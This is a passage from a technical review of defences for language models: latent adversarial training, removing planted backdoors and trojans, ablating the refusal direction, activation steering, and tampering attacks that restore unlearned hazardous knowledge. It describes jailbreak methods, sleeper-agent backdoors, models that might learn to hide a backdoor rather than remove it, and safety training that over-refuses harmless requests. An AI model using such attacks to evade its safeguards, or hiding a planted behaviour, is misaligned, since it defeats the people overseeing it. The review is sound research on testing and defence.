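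Readers of Jermyn's post raised the different objection that the training might teach a model to hide the switch instead of removing it. Jermyn agreed that this could happen, and argued that developers must use LAT from the start of training because a model that has already learned to deceive may have internals too obscure for the adversary to find the switch.

### Trojans and novel attacks

Casper and colleagues tested untargeted LAT on three tasks. For each task, they planted trojans in a model by fine-tuning it on poisoned data. They then fine-tuned it on clean data without triggers, using adversarial perturbations at the input, adversarial perturbations at a hidden layer, or random perturbations of the same size at that hidden layer. They varied the perturbation radius and the length of training, and compared each method's best trade-offs between ordinary and robust performance.

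The image classifier had eight trojans, four triggered by a patch and four by a natural feature of some photographs. The novel attacks were 18 distortions from the later version of ImageNet-UA. LAT gave the best trade-offs in every test. Measured by the area under the trade-off curve, it improved robustness to the novel attacks and the patch trojans by 68% more than pixel training did, but its advantage on the natural-feature trojans was only 1.5%. Pixel training usually made the model more vulnerable to the novel attacks.

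The text classifier had to recognize descriptions of people being injured. Each trojan was a mislabelled example repeated 250 times in the training data, and the novel attacks were texts that people wrote to fool such classifiers. The improvements from LAT were only about 1% larger than those from perturbing embeddings, and some of the best trade-offs came from the other methods.

For text generation, Casper and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-chat eight trojans, each a keyword that triggered a nonsensical reply. They ran the experiment with two datasets of conversations. LAT removed the trojans better than embedding training with one dataset but worse with the other, BeaverTails. The trojans were identical, so LAT's success depended on the clean data as well as the trojan. LAT was still better than embedding training at making the model forget harmful text from BeaverTails.

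Across the three tasks, LAT did better than input-space training in four of the five trojan comparisons, though by 1.5% or less in two of them. Some text-generation runs entrenched the trojan, making the model more likely to give the planted reply. This happened with all three kinds of perturbation, at certain settings and stopping points. Casper and colleagues present these runs as cautionary examples, not as a measure of how often training fails. A developer who didn't know the trigger would have no direct way to notice the problem.

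### Removing a backdoor without its trigger

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that it isn't clear how to check that a chatbot resists all jailbreaks, because adversarial text is so hard to find. Trojans partly avoid this problem because the experimenter already knows an input that makes the model fail. The experimenter can hide this input from the defender, then use it to test whether training in the relaxed space protected the model against that specific real attack.

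Sheshadri and colleagues ran this test on five chatbots in which other researchers had planted backdoors. Each chatbot gave harmful answers when a prompt contained its trigger. The defender knew only roughly what the harmful answers were like, and trained on a separate collection of harmful text. Sheshadri and colleagues used DPO to train the models to prefer harmless answers, with and without targeted perturbations at four layers. The table gives the average safety score that a rating model assigned to the answers, where higher is safer.

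| Backdoor | Before, with trigger | DPO, with trigger | DPO and LAT, with trigger | DPO and LAT, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| 2 | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| 3 | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| 4 | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

On the fifth model, DPO alone entrenched the backdoor and left the score at −12.71. Adding a red team's guesses at the trigger didn't help, but adding both the guesses and LAT raised the score to 2.43. Across the five models, DPO alone entrenched one backdoor, while DPO with LAT entrenched none and greatly weakened all five.

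However, the triggers in the table still lowered the scores of the LAT-trained models by 1.1 to 3.9 points, even though the defender knew what kind of harm to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they suggest that LAT solves the problem of sleeper agents, models with a planted harmful behaviour that survives safety training. Results were mixed in Casper and colleagues' text-generation experiments, where the defender knew neither the trigger nor the reply.

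Adding LAT to DPO did little harm to general ability. It lowered MMLU scores by at most one percentage point in nine of ten comparisons, and by 2.3 points in the other.

*BEEAR* (2024) reports that backdoor triggers shift a model's internal vectors in a fairly uniform way, so a defender can search for the shift and train against it, possibly without knowing the trigger. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), this method cut the success of several backdoors, including sleeper agents, to near zero.

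Other researchers are studying whether backdoors share internal mechanisms. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes planting a backdoor with a known trigger and then training it away, which may also weaken an unknown one. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment with eight planted backdoors, in which researchers removed one at a time and measured the effect on the others.

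### Jailbreaks and unlearning

To defend against jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with refusal training and embedding perturbations. The table shows the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B, which is the share of harmful requests for which an automated grader judged the attack successful. In a prefilled reply, the attacker writes the opening. A many-shot attack puts many example exchanges in the prompt.

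| Training | PAIR | Prefilled reply | GCG | Many-shot with GCG | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 16.5% | 63.8% |
| refusals only | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 3.3% | 63.9% |
| refusals, embedding perturbations and LAT | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 0% | 61.3% |

The combined method lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.5 points, but the model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. The absolute success rates depend heavily on the grader. PAIR's success rate against the original model was 54.0% with a second grader instead of 8.9%, though the two graders ranked the methods similarly.

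The Llama-3 results don't isolate the effect of perturbing hidden layers, because no version used embedding perturbations without LAT. The Llama-2 experiments included such a version, but embedding perturbations alone had already reduced every attack's success rate to 4.3% or less, which left LAT little room to improve. On Llama-3, untargeted perturbations harmed general ability less than targeted ones and gave similar or slightly worse protection in most tests, but much worse protection against GCG and prefilled replies.

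Sheshadri and colleagues also used LAT to make models forget dangerous knowledge. Training Zephyr-7B to do badly on biology texts lowered its accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 62.5% to 37.4%. Adding LAT lowered it to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But retraining on just two of the forgotten examples raised accuracy to 63.0% for the model trained without LAT and 55.4% for the model trained with it, so LAT had hidden the knowledge more thoroughly but hadn't removed it.

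### Training without the refusal direction

A ball around a hidden state extends in thousands of directions, and most of them may have nothing to do with jailbreaks. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, chose a single direction instead. They averaged a model's hidden states h(x) over a set H of harmful requests and a set B of harmless ones, and took the difference:

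$$r=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}h(x)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}h(x)$$

Earlier research had found that many chatbots stop refusing if someone removes this refusal direction from their hidden states. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, the removal is

$$h'(x)=h(x)-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}h(x)$$

Yu and colleagues' method, ReFAT, trains the model to refuse harmful requests even when its refusal direction is missing. The direction changes as the model learns, so they recompute it every four training steps. ReFAT takes one backward and about 1.5 forward passes per step, compared with 11 of each for LAT or CAT.

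They chose this perturbation because real jailbreaks seem to have a similar effect. They compared hidden states before and after four kinds of successful attack, and found that the average shift pointed away from refusal much more than expected by chance. When they restored the refusal component to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks almost always failed. This result is weaker evidence than the shift, because adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse even harmless requests, so it could block an attack that works in some other way.

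The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. Attack success is the share of 400 harmful requests on which an attack worked, averaged over three automated judges. MT-Bench scores here are on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Refusal direction removed | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 7.24 |
| refusals only | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 6.85 |
| CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 6.94 |
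| LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 6.54 |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 6.98 |

ReFAT did best against PAIR and against removal of the refusal direction, while LAT did best against GCG. On Mistral-7B, PAIR succeeded on 45.7% of requests after CAT but only 21.8% after ReFAT, so ReFAT may help with the rewritten requests that CAT handles poorly. The comparison with LAT is less controlled because Yu and colleagues used a model that Sheshadri and colleagues had already trained on other data.

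The ReFAT model remained vulnerable to some attacks that led it to answer in another language or an informal dialect. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the refusal direction from a wider range of instructions than they used.

A later method, from *Beyond Surface Alignment* by Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), removes the direction at random layers and tokens, and also trains the model on replies with a harmful opening. They report that it lowers attack success by about 95% across four model families. Unlike Yu and colleagues, they compute the direction only once, because recomputing it during training gave unstable results.

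In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) repeatedly find the direction the model currently relies on to refuse, remove it along with all the earlier ones, and retrain the model to refuse without them. This lowered average attack success across six jailbreak methods to 1.6%. The models still answered 88.5% of harmless prompts on average.

LAT itself doesn't seem to spread refusal over more directions. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compared the original Llama-2-7B-chat with one version trained with LAT and another trained with embedding training. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variance in the differences between harmful and harmless prompts in the LAT version, compared with 54% in the original and 49% after embedding training. When each model's own refusal direction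 was removed, the LAT version still refused 16.9% of harmful requests and the original 20.4%, a difference that could be chance. The version with embedding training refused 38.1%. The LAT version did resist better when the removed direction came from the original model, so testing it with another model's direction can make it look safer than it is.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found that training a small model on refusals with repetitive openings concentrated refusal in a few directions, while varied openings made it harder to remove. Some differences between defences may therefore come from the refusals in their training data rather than from the perturbations.

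### Human attackers

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave experienced attackers a chat window and up to 30 minutes per attempt. They tested several defended versions of Llama-3-8B, including one trained with LAT, on 240 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests for which an attack succeeded. The middle column counts a request as a success if any of six automated attacks worked.

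| Defence | Six automated attacks | Human attackers |
|---|---|---|
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| RR, which disrupts harmful hidden states | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| DeRTa, which trains on the model's replies | 68.3% | 87.9% |

No single automated attack succeeded on more than 5.8% of requests against the LAT model. Each automated attack had one turn, whereas most successful human attacks across all the defences in the study took several. Comparing human and automated attacks therefore doesn't separate the effect of human skill from that of longer conversations. Li and colleagues also didn't report a human success rate for the undefended model, so the comparison doesn't show whether LAT helped against human attackers. Several attackers found the LAT model harder to break than most, though one thought it only marginally harder than ordinary Llama-3. Some also noticed that it refused harmless questions.

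### Resemblance or general regularization

LAT might work because its perturbations resemble the changes that real attacks cause in hidden states. It might also work because training under any disturbance regularizes the model, making it less sensitive to small changes in general. Both could contribute. If resemblance explains the gains, protection should be strongest against new attacks that shift the hidden state in the directions used in training. If general regularization explains them, protection should be more even across attacks.

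Yu and colleagues' measurements support the resemblance account, as does the finding that training with targeted perturbations defends better against GCG and prefilled replies than training with untargeted ones. Casper and colleagues' control with random perturbations also counts against a simple regularization account, at least for images, where LAT consistently did better. The evidence is weaker for text classification, where random perturbations sometimes matched LAT.

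However, random noise of the same length as the adversarial perturbation is a weak control. A hidden state in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction. It may barely affect behaviour that an adversarial vector of the same length changes completely. A better control would scale the noise until it raised the training loss as much as the adversarial perturbation does. If training with the scaled noise protected the model equally well, the direction of the perturbation would matter little.

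Researchers could also run LAT with the refusal direction excluded from the perturbations, again matched for their effect on the loss. If protection against jailbreaks fell sharply, that would support the resemblance explanation for refusal. Yu and colleagues could also test ReFAT by removing other directions that affect the model's behavior but not its refusals. Their comparison with refusal training alone shows that removing the refusal direction helps, but not whether removing a different direction would help as much.

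All these comparisons should account for excessive refusal. Coalson and Hong found that refusal training alone cut average attack success on Llama-2-7B from 14.2% to 2.2%. But the model then answered only 30% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, down from 72%. Researchers should therefore compare defences that refuse such requests at the same rate and are trained on the same refusals.

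Backdoors allow a more direct test, because the experimenter can measure how the real trigger shifts the hidden state. If resemblance matters, LAT should weaken a backdoor more when its perturbations come closer to that shift. Sheshadri and colleagues' models would suit this test, since the triggers are known and LAT weakened some of the backdoors much more than others.

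## Whether any prompt can produce a steered hidden state

Latent adversarial training perturbs hidden states in the hope that some real prompts have a similar effect. Activation steering also changes hidden states, but it does so while the model is running, to control its behaviour without retraining. At a chosen layer, the operator adds the same vector v at every token position:

$$\tilde h_i = F(\tilde h_{<i},\, s_i) + \lambda v$$

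Here λ sets the steering strength, and F computes the state at position i from the current token sᵢ and the earlier states, which steering has already changed.

The vector is usually a difference of means, like the refusal direction in Yu and colleagues' defence. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports such a direction in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing it largely stopped refusals, and adding it made one model refuse a harmless request to list the health benefits of yoga.

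Researchers often take such results as evidence that safety training is brittle. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) object in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that most users can only send text. They prove that steering almost surely puts a model into a state that no text produces exactly.

### The non-surjectivity theorems

A function is surjective if it reaches every point of its target space. The map from prompts to hidden states can't be surjective, because prompts are countable (they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), while the space of hidden states is continuous. The hidden states that prompts produce are therefore also countable, so they take up no volume in that space.

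Suppose first that v is drawn from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian. At the first token, a steered state can match another prompt's natural state only if λv equals the difference between two natural states. There are only countably many such differences, so λv equals one of them with probability zero. At later tokens, F also depends on the steered states at earlier tokens, so the proof needs a different argument.

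That tool also covers difference-of-means vectors, which aren't random because they come from the model's own states. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer's hidden states are real-analytic functions of its parameters. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Mishra and colleagues apply this to the squared distance between one prompt's steered state and another's natural state. If they can find one parameter setting where the distance isn't zero, the two states can match only on a set of parameters with no volume. Random initialization almost surely avoids that set, and the 2025 paper also proves that a finite number of gradient descent steps won't lead into it.

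For example, suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and three prompts produce the states θ, θ² and θ³. Subtracting the first state from the second gives the steering vector θ² − θ. Adding this vector to the third state gives θ³ + θ² − θ, which equals one of the three original states only if θ is −2, −1, 0 or 1. A θ drawn at random from a continuous range almost never has one of these values. But adding the vector to the first state gives θ + θ² − θ = θ², which is the second prompt's state for every θ. To exclude such cases, the theorem requires at least two prompts on each side of the difference.

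The proof also assumes that the prompts on each side vary in length and don't all have the same token at any position. Mishra and colleagues expect any practical dataset to meet this assumption, but chat models wrap every request in a template, so the prompts start and end with the same tokens. Arditi and colleagues take their averages at the closing template tokens. The proof can probably be repaired, since it only needs one parameter setting without a match, but the published version relies on the assumption.

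An adversary could also set v to the difference between two prompts' states at one position, making them match there. Mishra and colleagues prove that if the adversary adds the same vector at the next position, the states almost surely differ again. This result depends on reusing the vector, but the adversary in latent adversarial training can choose a new perturbation at each position, so it could copy another prompt's states exactly if the radius were large enough.

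The obstacle is that text is discrete. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that if an attacker can choose any embeddings, a standard transformer can reach every hidden state. Each block normalizes its input x, applies a function f and adds the result back to x. To reach a target y, the attacker needs an x that satisfies

$$x = y - f(N(x))$$

where N is the normalization. N keeps its output within a fixed size, so f(N(x)) is bounded and the right-hand side maps a large enough ball into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a solution, and the argument carries over to whole sequences and stacks of blocks. Jiang and Haghtalab found embeddings that made GPT-2, a model from 2019, output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article.

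Someone who feeds their own embeddings into an open model could therefore, in principle, reproduce any steered state without intervening in a hidden layer. The theorem doesn't give a practical way to find those embeddings, and Jiang and Haghtalab note that it doesn't apply directly to attackers who can only send text.

### Inverting steered states

Mishra and colleagues tested their claim on three small chat models: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They steered each model away from refusal on ten harmful requests and towards an "evil" persona on ten ordinary questions. Then they tried to find prompts that produced the steered states.

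They used SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its hidden states. Different prompts almost surely produce different states, and the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. SipIt therefore tries tokens at the first position until one produces the observed state, keeps that token and moves on to the next position. It uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, in an average of 28 seconds each. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour.

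SipIt recovered every prompt from its natural states, but on steered states it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When Mishra and colleagues instead took the nearest token at each position, they usually recovered the original prompt, and the model responded to it as it would without steering. For example, one recovered prompt, a request for a program to hack into a secure network, differed from the original only in a special token at the end, and the model refused it.

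The failure at the first token is weak evidence about jailbreaks. The first token's hidden state depends only on that token, so it has only as many possible values as there are tokens in the vocabulary. A jailbreak can change that state only by starting with a different token, whereas steering shifts it directly. To have the same effect as steering, a prompt may only need to produce states close to the steered ones later, when the model begins to answer.

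Mishra and colleagues partly addressed this by testing longer prompts. They placed up to 64 harmful requests, each with a steered answer, before the test request. They then compared the natural states with the steered ones over the test request and its steered answer. Llama-3.2-1B began to comply after 32 to 64 examples, but its states were closest to the steered ones with no examples and moved further away as examples were added. For the other two models, the distance rose only slightly.

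Mishra and colleagues conclude that many-example prompts and steering work by different mechanisms, but the total distance between the prompted and steered states includes every change the examples cause, even those unrelated to refusal. Suppose steering moves a state by 5 units along the refusal direction, and a long prompt moves it by the same 5 units and also by 12 units in unrelated directions. The prompted state is then 12 units from the steered state, while the unsteered state is only 5 units from it. The prompt therefore appears to have moved the state away from the steered one, even though it reproduced the whole effect of steering.

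Measuring the shift along the steering vector alone would show whether this happened. There is some reason to expect it, because Arditi and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes suppress the refusal direction, and Yu and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks shift states away from refusal.

Other searches failed too. When Mishra and colleagues told Llama-3.2-1B to copy a steered answer, it did so word for word, but its hidden states didn't match the steered ones. They also trained prefixes of up to 15 free vectors, but these didn't reproduce the steered answers. Schwinn and colleagues had already broken models' safety training with embedding attacks, so the prefixes' failure may partly reflect a weak search.

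### Steering a latent-trained model

Mishra and colleagues also compared steering with a simple prompt attack that forces the model's reply to begin with "Here". The prompt attack works only if the attacker can write the start of the reply, which some chat interfaces don't allow. The table shows the share of 572 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded. The latent-trained model is Sheshadri and colleagues' version of Llama-3-8B.

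| Model | No attack | "Here" attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.559 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.477 | 0.774 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.397 | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.038 | 0.928 | 0.990 |
| Llama-3-8B, latent-trained | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.910 |

Latent training reduced the success rate of the "Here" attack to 0.000 but barely lowered that of steering, which remained at 0.910. Mishra and colleagues cite this as evidence that a model can be vulnerable to steering without a corresponding vulnerability to prompts. Any reply without a common refusal phrase counts as a success, even if it is useless to the attacker, so the scores may overstate the harm. This is unlikely to explain such a large gap, however.

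The example shows this for only one prompt attack. In tests by Li, Han and colleagues, human attackers succeeded on about three quarters of requests against a latent-trained Llama-3-8B, probably the same published model. The requests and scoring differed, but the steering result was a much better indication of what people could do than the "Here" result.

Steering still isn't a good test of robustness, because it succeeded on at least 91% of requests for every model that Mishra and colleagues tried and so could hardly distinguish a robust model from a fragile one. Jermyn foresaw this problem for latent adversaries with too much freedom. A steering test would be more informative if it recorded the smallest λ that makes each model comply, scaled to the typical size of that model's hidden states.

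### Exact and approximate reachability

Exact equality is too strict a standard for judging risk. Suppose someone adds a random vector of length one billionth to a hidden state. By the same argument, almost surely no prompt produces the new state exactly, but the model will behave as before. On a real computer, the change would usually disappear in rounding. Mishra and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't cover quantization, which stores numbers at low precision, though a 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-1B gave similar experimental results.

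What matters for an attacker is whether a prompt comes close enough to have the same effect. Suppose the steered model prefers a harmful next token to a refusal by a margin m, and moving the hidden states by a distance d changes that preference by at most Ld. A prompt p with states h(p) then produces the same choice if

$$\lVert h(p)-\tilde h\rVert < \frac{m}{L}$$

where h̃ stands for the steered states. If m is 3 and L is 2, any prompt within a distance of 1.5 is close enough. The theorems say only that the distance is almost surely not zero. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work.

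Counting prompts also can't settle whether any of them produces a given steered state. A hidden state in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 coordinates, and dividing the range of each into ten intervals gives 10⁴⁰⁹⁶ cells. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts than cells once prompts are a little over 800 tokens long. So there are enough prompts for one to land close to the steered state, but their hidden states aren't spread evenly, and most cells may still be empty.

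Nikolaou and colleagues proved that SipIt still recovers the original prompt when the hidden states are slightly perturbed. The proof requires the perturbation at each position to be less than half the distance between the two closest states that different tokens could produce there after the same preceding text. An inversion test with some tolerance would therefore treat weakly steered states as reachable. However, the perturbation needed to change the model's behaviour may be much larger or smaller than this limit, which only concerns telling tokens apart.

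Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how close steering comes to the effect of a known prompt. They gave models instructions that bring out a trait such as sycophancy, and recorded the change Δ_P in the hidden states. They then compared it with the change Δ_S caused by steering:

$$\text{relative error}=\frac{\lVert\Delta_P-\Delta_S\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_P\rVert}$$

An error of 0 is a perfect match, and an unsteered model has an error of 1. On Llama-3.2-3B, methods that steer a single layer had errors above 1 at that layer, so their states were further from the prompted states than the unsteered model's were. In later layers the error fell below 1. The match is poor partly because a prompt changes the states strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, while ordinary steering adds the same vector to every token.

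Heyman and Vandeputte also trained a method that steers every layer and adjusts its strength at each token. From layer 10 onwards, the steered states were closer to the prompted states than the states from two equivalent prompts were to each other. So steered states can come very close to states that a prompt produces, even if they never match exactly. This doesn't show that some prompt produces states close to those from the usual refusal vector, because the researchers started with prompts and trained the steering to imitate them.

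A prompt may also cause the same behaviour without coming close to the steered state, just as real words far from the box's worst point broke the three-word model. Heyman and Vandeputte scored Llama-3.2-3B on how strongly it showed three traits, including the "evil" persona that Mishra and colleagues used. Instructions in the prompt scored 91.5 on average, while ordinary difference-of-means steering of one layer scored 28.9 with equally coherent answers. So the fact that steering can make a model act "evil" is no evidence that prompts can't.

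Some attack searches that began in latent space, such as LARGO, have produced readable text that works as an attack. The theorems also do not rule out that models more vulnerable to steering tend to be more vulnerable to prompts, a correlation Che and colleagues found for related attacks.

### Copying attacks between models

Another argument against hidden-state attacks is that they rarely work on a second model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains this with two networks that give the same output for every input but represent the input differently. The first network turns an input x into a hidden vector φ(x) and outputs w·φ(x). The second has the hidden vector Q⁻¹φ(x) and the output weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Q cancels in the output, so any attack on the input changes both outputs equally.

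Now suppose an attacker adds a vector δ to the hidden state instead. The first network's output changes by w·δ and the second's by w·Qδ. If the attacker can add a vector of limited length, the best choice against the first network points along w. The share of its effect that carries over to the second network is

$$R=\frac{w\cdot Qw}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

If Q is a random rotation or reflection, R is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the copied attack is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. The average size of R, ignoring its sign, is about

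$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 4,096 coordinates, this is roughly 0.012, so a copied attack typically keeps about 1% of its original effect. The probability that it keeps at least 10% is less than three in a billion.

Real networks differ by more than a random rotation, but Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Perturbations of the input images worked almost as well on new classifiers as on the attacked ones. Perturbations of hidden layers worked much less well on new classifiers, though some at the first layer carried over.

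For language models, they trained prefixes of 80 embeddings to make a model answer harmful requests. The prefixes mostly had no effect on independently developed models with the same embedding size. But they often worked across 13 versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, consisting of the original and checkpoints from fine-tuning it on three datasets. The average cosine similarity between these versions' hidden states was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. The prefixes varied greatly in strength between training runs, which makes the language-model results less certain.

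They also tested 16 models that accept both text and images. Text suffixes trained on two of the models had success rates from 0% to 100% on the other 14. Earlier studies had failed to transfer image jailbreaks between such models. Gupta and colleagues attribute that failure to the component that converts an image into vectors for the language model, since each model learns its own conversion. When they attacked the converted vectors directly, the attacks transferred to models with similar internal representations.

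None of this shows that hidden-state attacks fail to correspond to real inputs. Suppose some real input x′ produces the perturbed state in the first network, so that φ(x′) = φ(x) + δ. In the second network, the same input produces

$$Q^{-1}\varphi(x')=Q^{-1}\varphi(x)+Q^{-1}\delta$$

The attack on the second network therefore requires the vector Q⁻¹δ, and copying δ fails because it is in the wrong coordinates. The input x′ still breaks both networks. If no such input exists, copying δ fails in the same way, so a defender can't infer from the failure whether the attack is realizable. Latent adversarial training avoids the coordinate mismatch because it computes new perturbations for the model being trained.

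Whether an attack transfers to other models is no better as a test of realizability. A steering vector that works on several fine-tuned versions of Llama may still create a hidden state that no prompt can produce, since the models could share a weakness that prompts can't reach. An image jailbreak can also be realizable without transferring, because an attacker can upload it to the model it was designed for even if it works on no other model.

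## Predicting prompt attacks from tampering attacks

Steering almost surely puts a model into hidden states that no prompt produces exactly, but such attacks may still help an evaluator assess vulnerability to prompts. If the models most vulnerable to tampering are also the most vulnerable to prompt attacks, a tampering test can predict prompt attacks without anyone finding a prompt that produces the tampered state. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern across 65 models. They count any change to a model's embeddings, hidden states or weights as tampering.

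### Eleven attacks on forgotten knowledge

Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget hazardous biology. They saved eight checkpoints from each training run and added one public model that other researchers had already trained. They measured accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 0.25 and the original model scores 0.70, and judged each attack by how much of the lost accuracy it restored.

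| Attack | What it does |
|---|---|
| GCG and AutoPrompt | use gradients to choose a string of tokens |
| BEAST | builds a string from tokens the model finds likely |
| PAIR | has a second model write and revise a suffix |
| Human prompt | presents the questions as an answer key checked by experts |
| Embedding attack | perturbs the embeddings of the test's opening line |
| Latent attack | perturbs the same line's hidden states at layer 5 |
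| Pruning | removes the 15% of weights that seem to matter least |
| Benign fine-tuning | trains the model on Wikipedia text |
| LoRA fine-tuning | trains small added matrices on biology texts |
| Full fine-tuning | trains all the weights on biology texts |

The first two rows cover three of the five prompt attacks, and the last six rows are the tampering attacks. Each attack had to find one string, perturbation or set of weights that worked for every question, so it couldn't force the right letter for a particular question. Fine-tuning took much less computation than GCG, which needed thousands of passes through the model. Most fine-tuning settings needed at most 16 training steps, though some ran to 25 or 50.

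Some of the 65 models had forgotten little, and others had lost much of their general ability along with the biology. Che and colleagues therefore gave each model M′ an unlearning score:

$$S(M')=\frac{[B(M)-B(M')]-[U(M)-U(M')]}{B(M)-0.25}$$

Here M is the original model, B is accuracy on WMDP-Bio, and U is general ability, a weighted average of three standard tests. A score of 1 means the model does no better than guessing on WMDP-Bio and keeps all its general ability. The best method was representation rerouting, which pushes the hidden states caused by hazardous text away from their usual directions. It lowered B from 0.70 to 0.26 and U by only 0.01, for a score of 0.96. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning, lowered B almost as much, but it also lowered U by 0.38 and scored 0.09. The correlations below weight each model by this score, so barely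 trained and badly damaged models have little influence.

### Three components

Che and colleagues first asked whether each of the eleven attacks measures a different weakness. They used principal component analysis, which looks for a few combined measures that account for most of the variation in a larger set. Three components explained 89% of the variation in attack success, which they take as a sign that the attacks exploit related mechanisms.

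The 89% figure is less informative than it sounds. Che and colleagues describe centring the results but not rescaling them, and attacks with large effects dominate such an analysis. Fine-tuning raised accuracy far more than prompts did, so much of the 89% may just reflect how the two biology fine-tuning attacks vary. The pairwise correlations are more direct evidence. The prompt attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, while the tampering attacks correlated less consistently, both with one another and with the prompt attacks.

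### Ranking models and bounding their vulnerability

For every model, Che and colleagues then compared each tampering attack with the strongest of the five prompt attacks. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a commercial summary of the experiment, lists the separate correlations. The summary may contain errors, but its 98% figure for fine-tuning matches the count Che and colleagues give.

| Tampering attack | Correlation with best prompt attack | Prompt attacks beaten | Average strength relative to prompts |
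|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.58 | 54% | 0.99 |
| Latent | 0.66 | 72% | 2.94 |
| Pruning | 0.87 | 20% | 0.17 |
| Benign fine-tuning | 0.84 | 51% | 1.72 |
| Stronger of LoRA and full fine-tuning | −0.16 | 98% | 8.12 |

Pruning recovered only about a sixth as much knowledge as a typical prompt attack, yet it best predicted which models were vulnerable to prompt attacks. The stronger of the two versions of fine-tuning on biology texts matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, but its success was almost unrelated to how well prompt attacks worked.

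Pruning or benign fine-tuning is the better test for choosing the more robust of two models, while biology fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of how bad a prompt attack could get. Casper recommends both uses in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*.

Che and colleagues compare this approach to engineering, where a building must withstand several times the load it will carry. The analogy fits the cautious estimate but not the ranking of models. A beam that holds three tonnes will hold one, because both loads act on the same scale. Fine-tuning and prompting don't share a scale, so a model that resists fine-tuning better than other models may resist prompting worse.

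### How loose the bound is

The next table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy for the checkpoint with the highest unlearning score from each method.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
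| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

For representation rerouting, the best prompt attack recovered 2 percentage points and the best tampering attack recovered 40. If the tampering result is a valid upper limit, the strongest possible prompt attack could recover between 2 and 40 points. A developer who serves the model only through a website can tell from this that the knowledge is still in the weights, but not whether a user could extract it.

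The two columns also rank the methods differently, with a rank correlation of about −0.16 across the eight unlearned models, similar to the figure for fine-tuning. A developer would choose representation rerouting over RMU based on the prompt attacks, but RMU based on the tampering attacks.

If the developer rejects any model that scores above 0.50 under attack, all eight models pass the prompt test, but only TAR's passes the tampering test. TAR's model has difficulty writing fluent text, so no useful model passes both tests. The seven rejections may be false alarms about prompt attacks, or the rejected models may be vulnerable to prompts that nobody has found yet.

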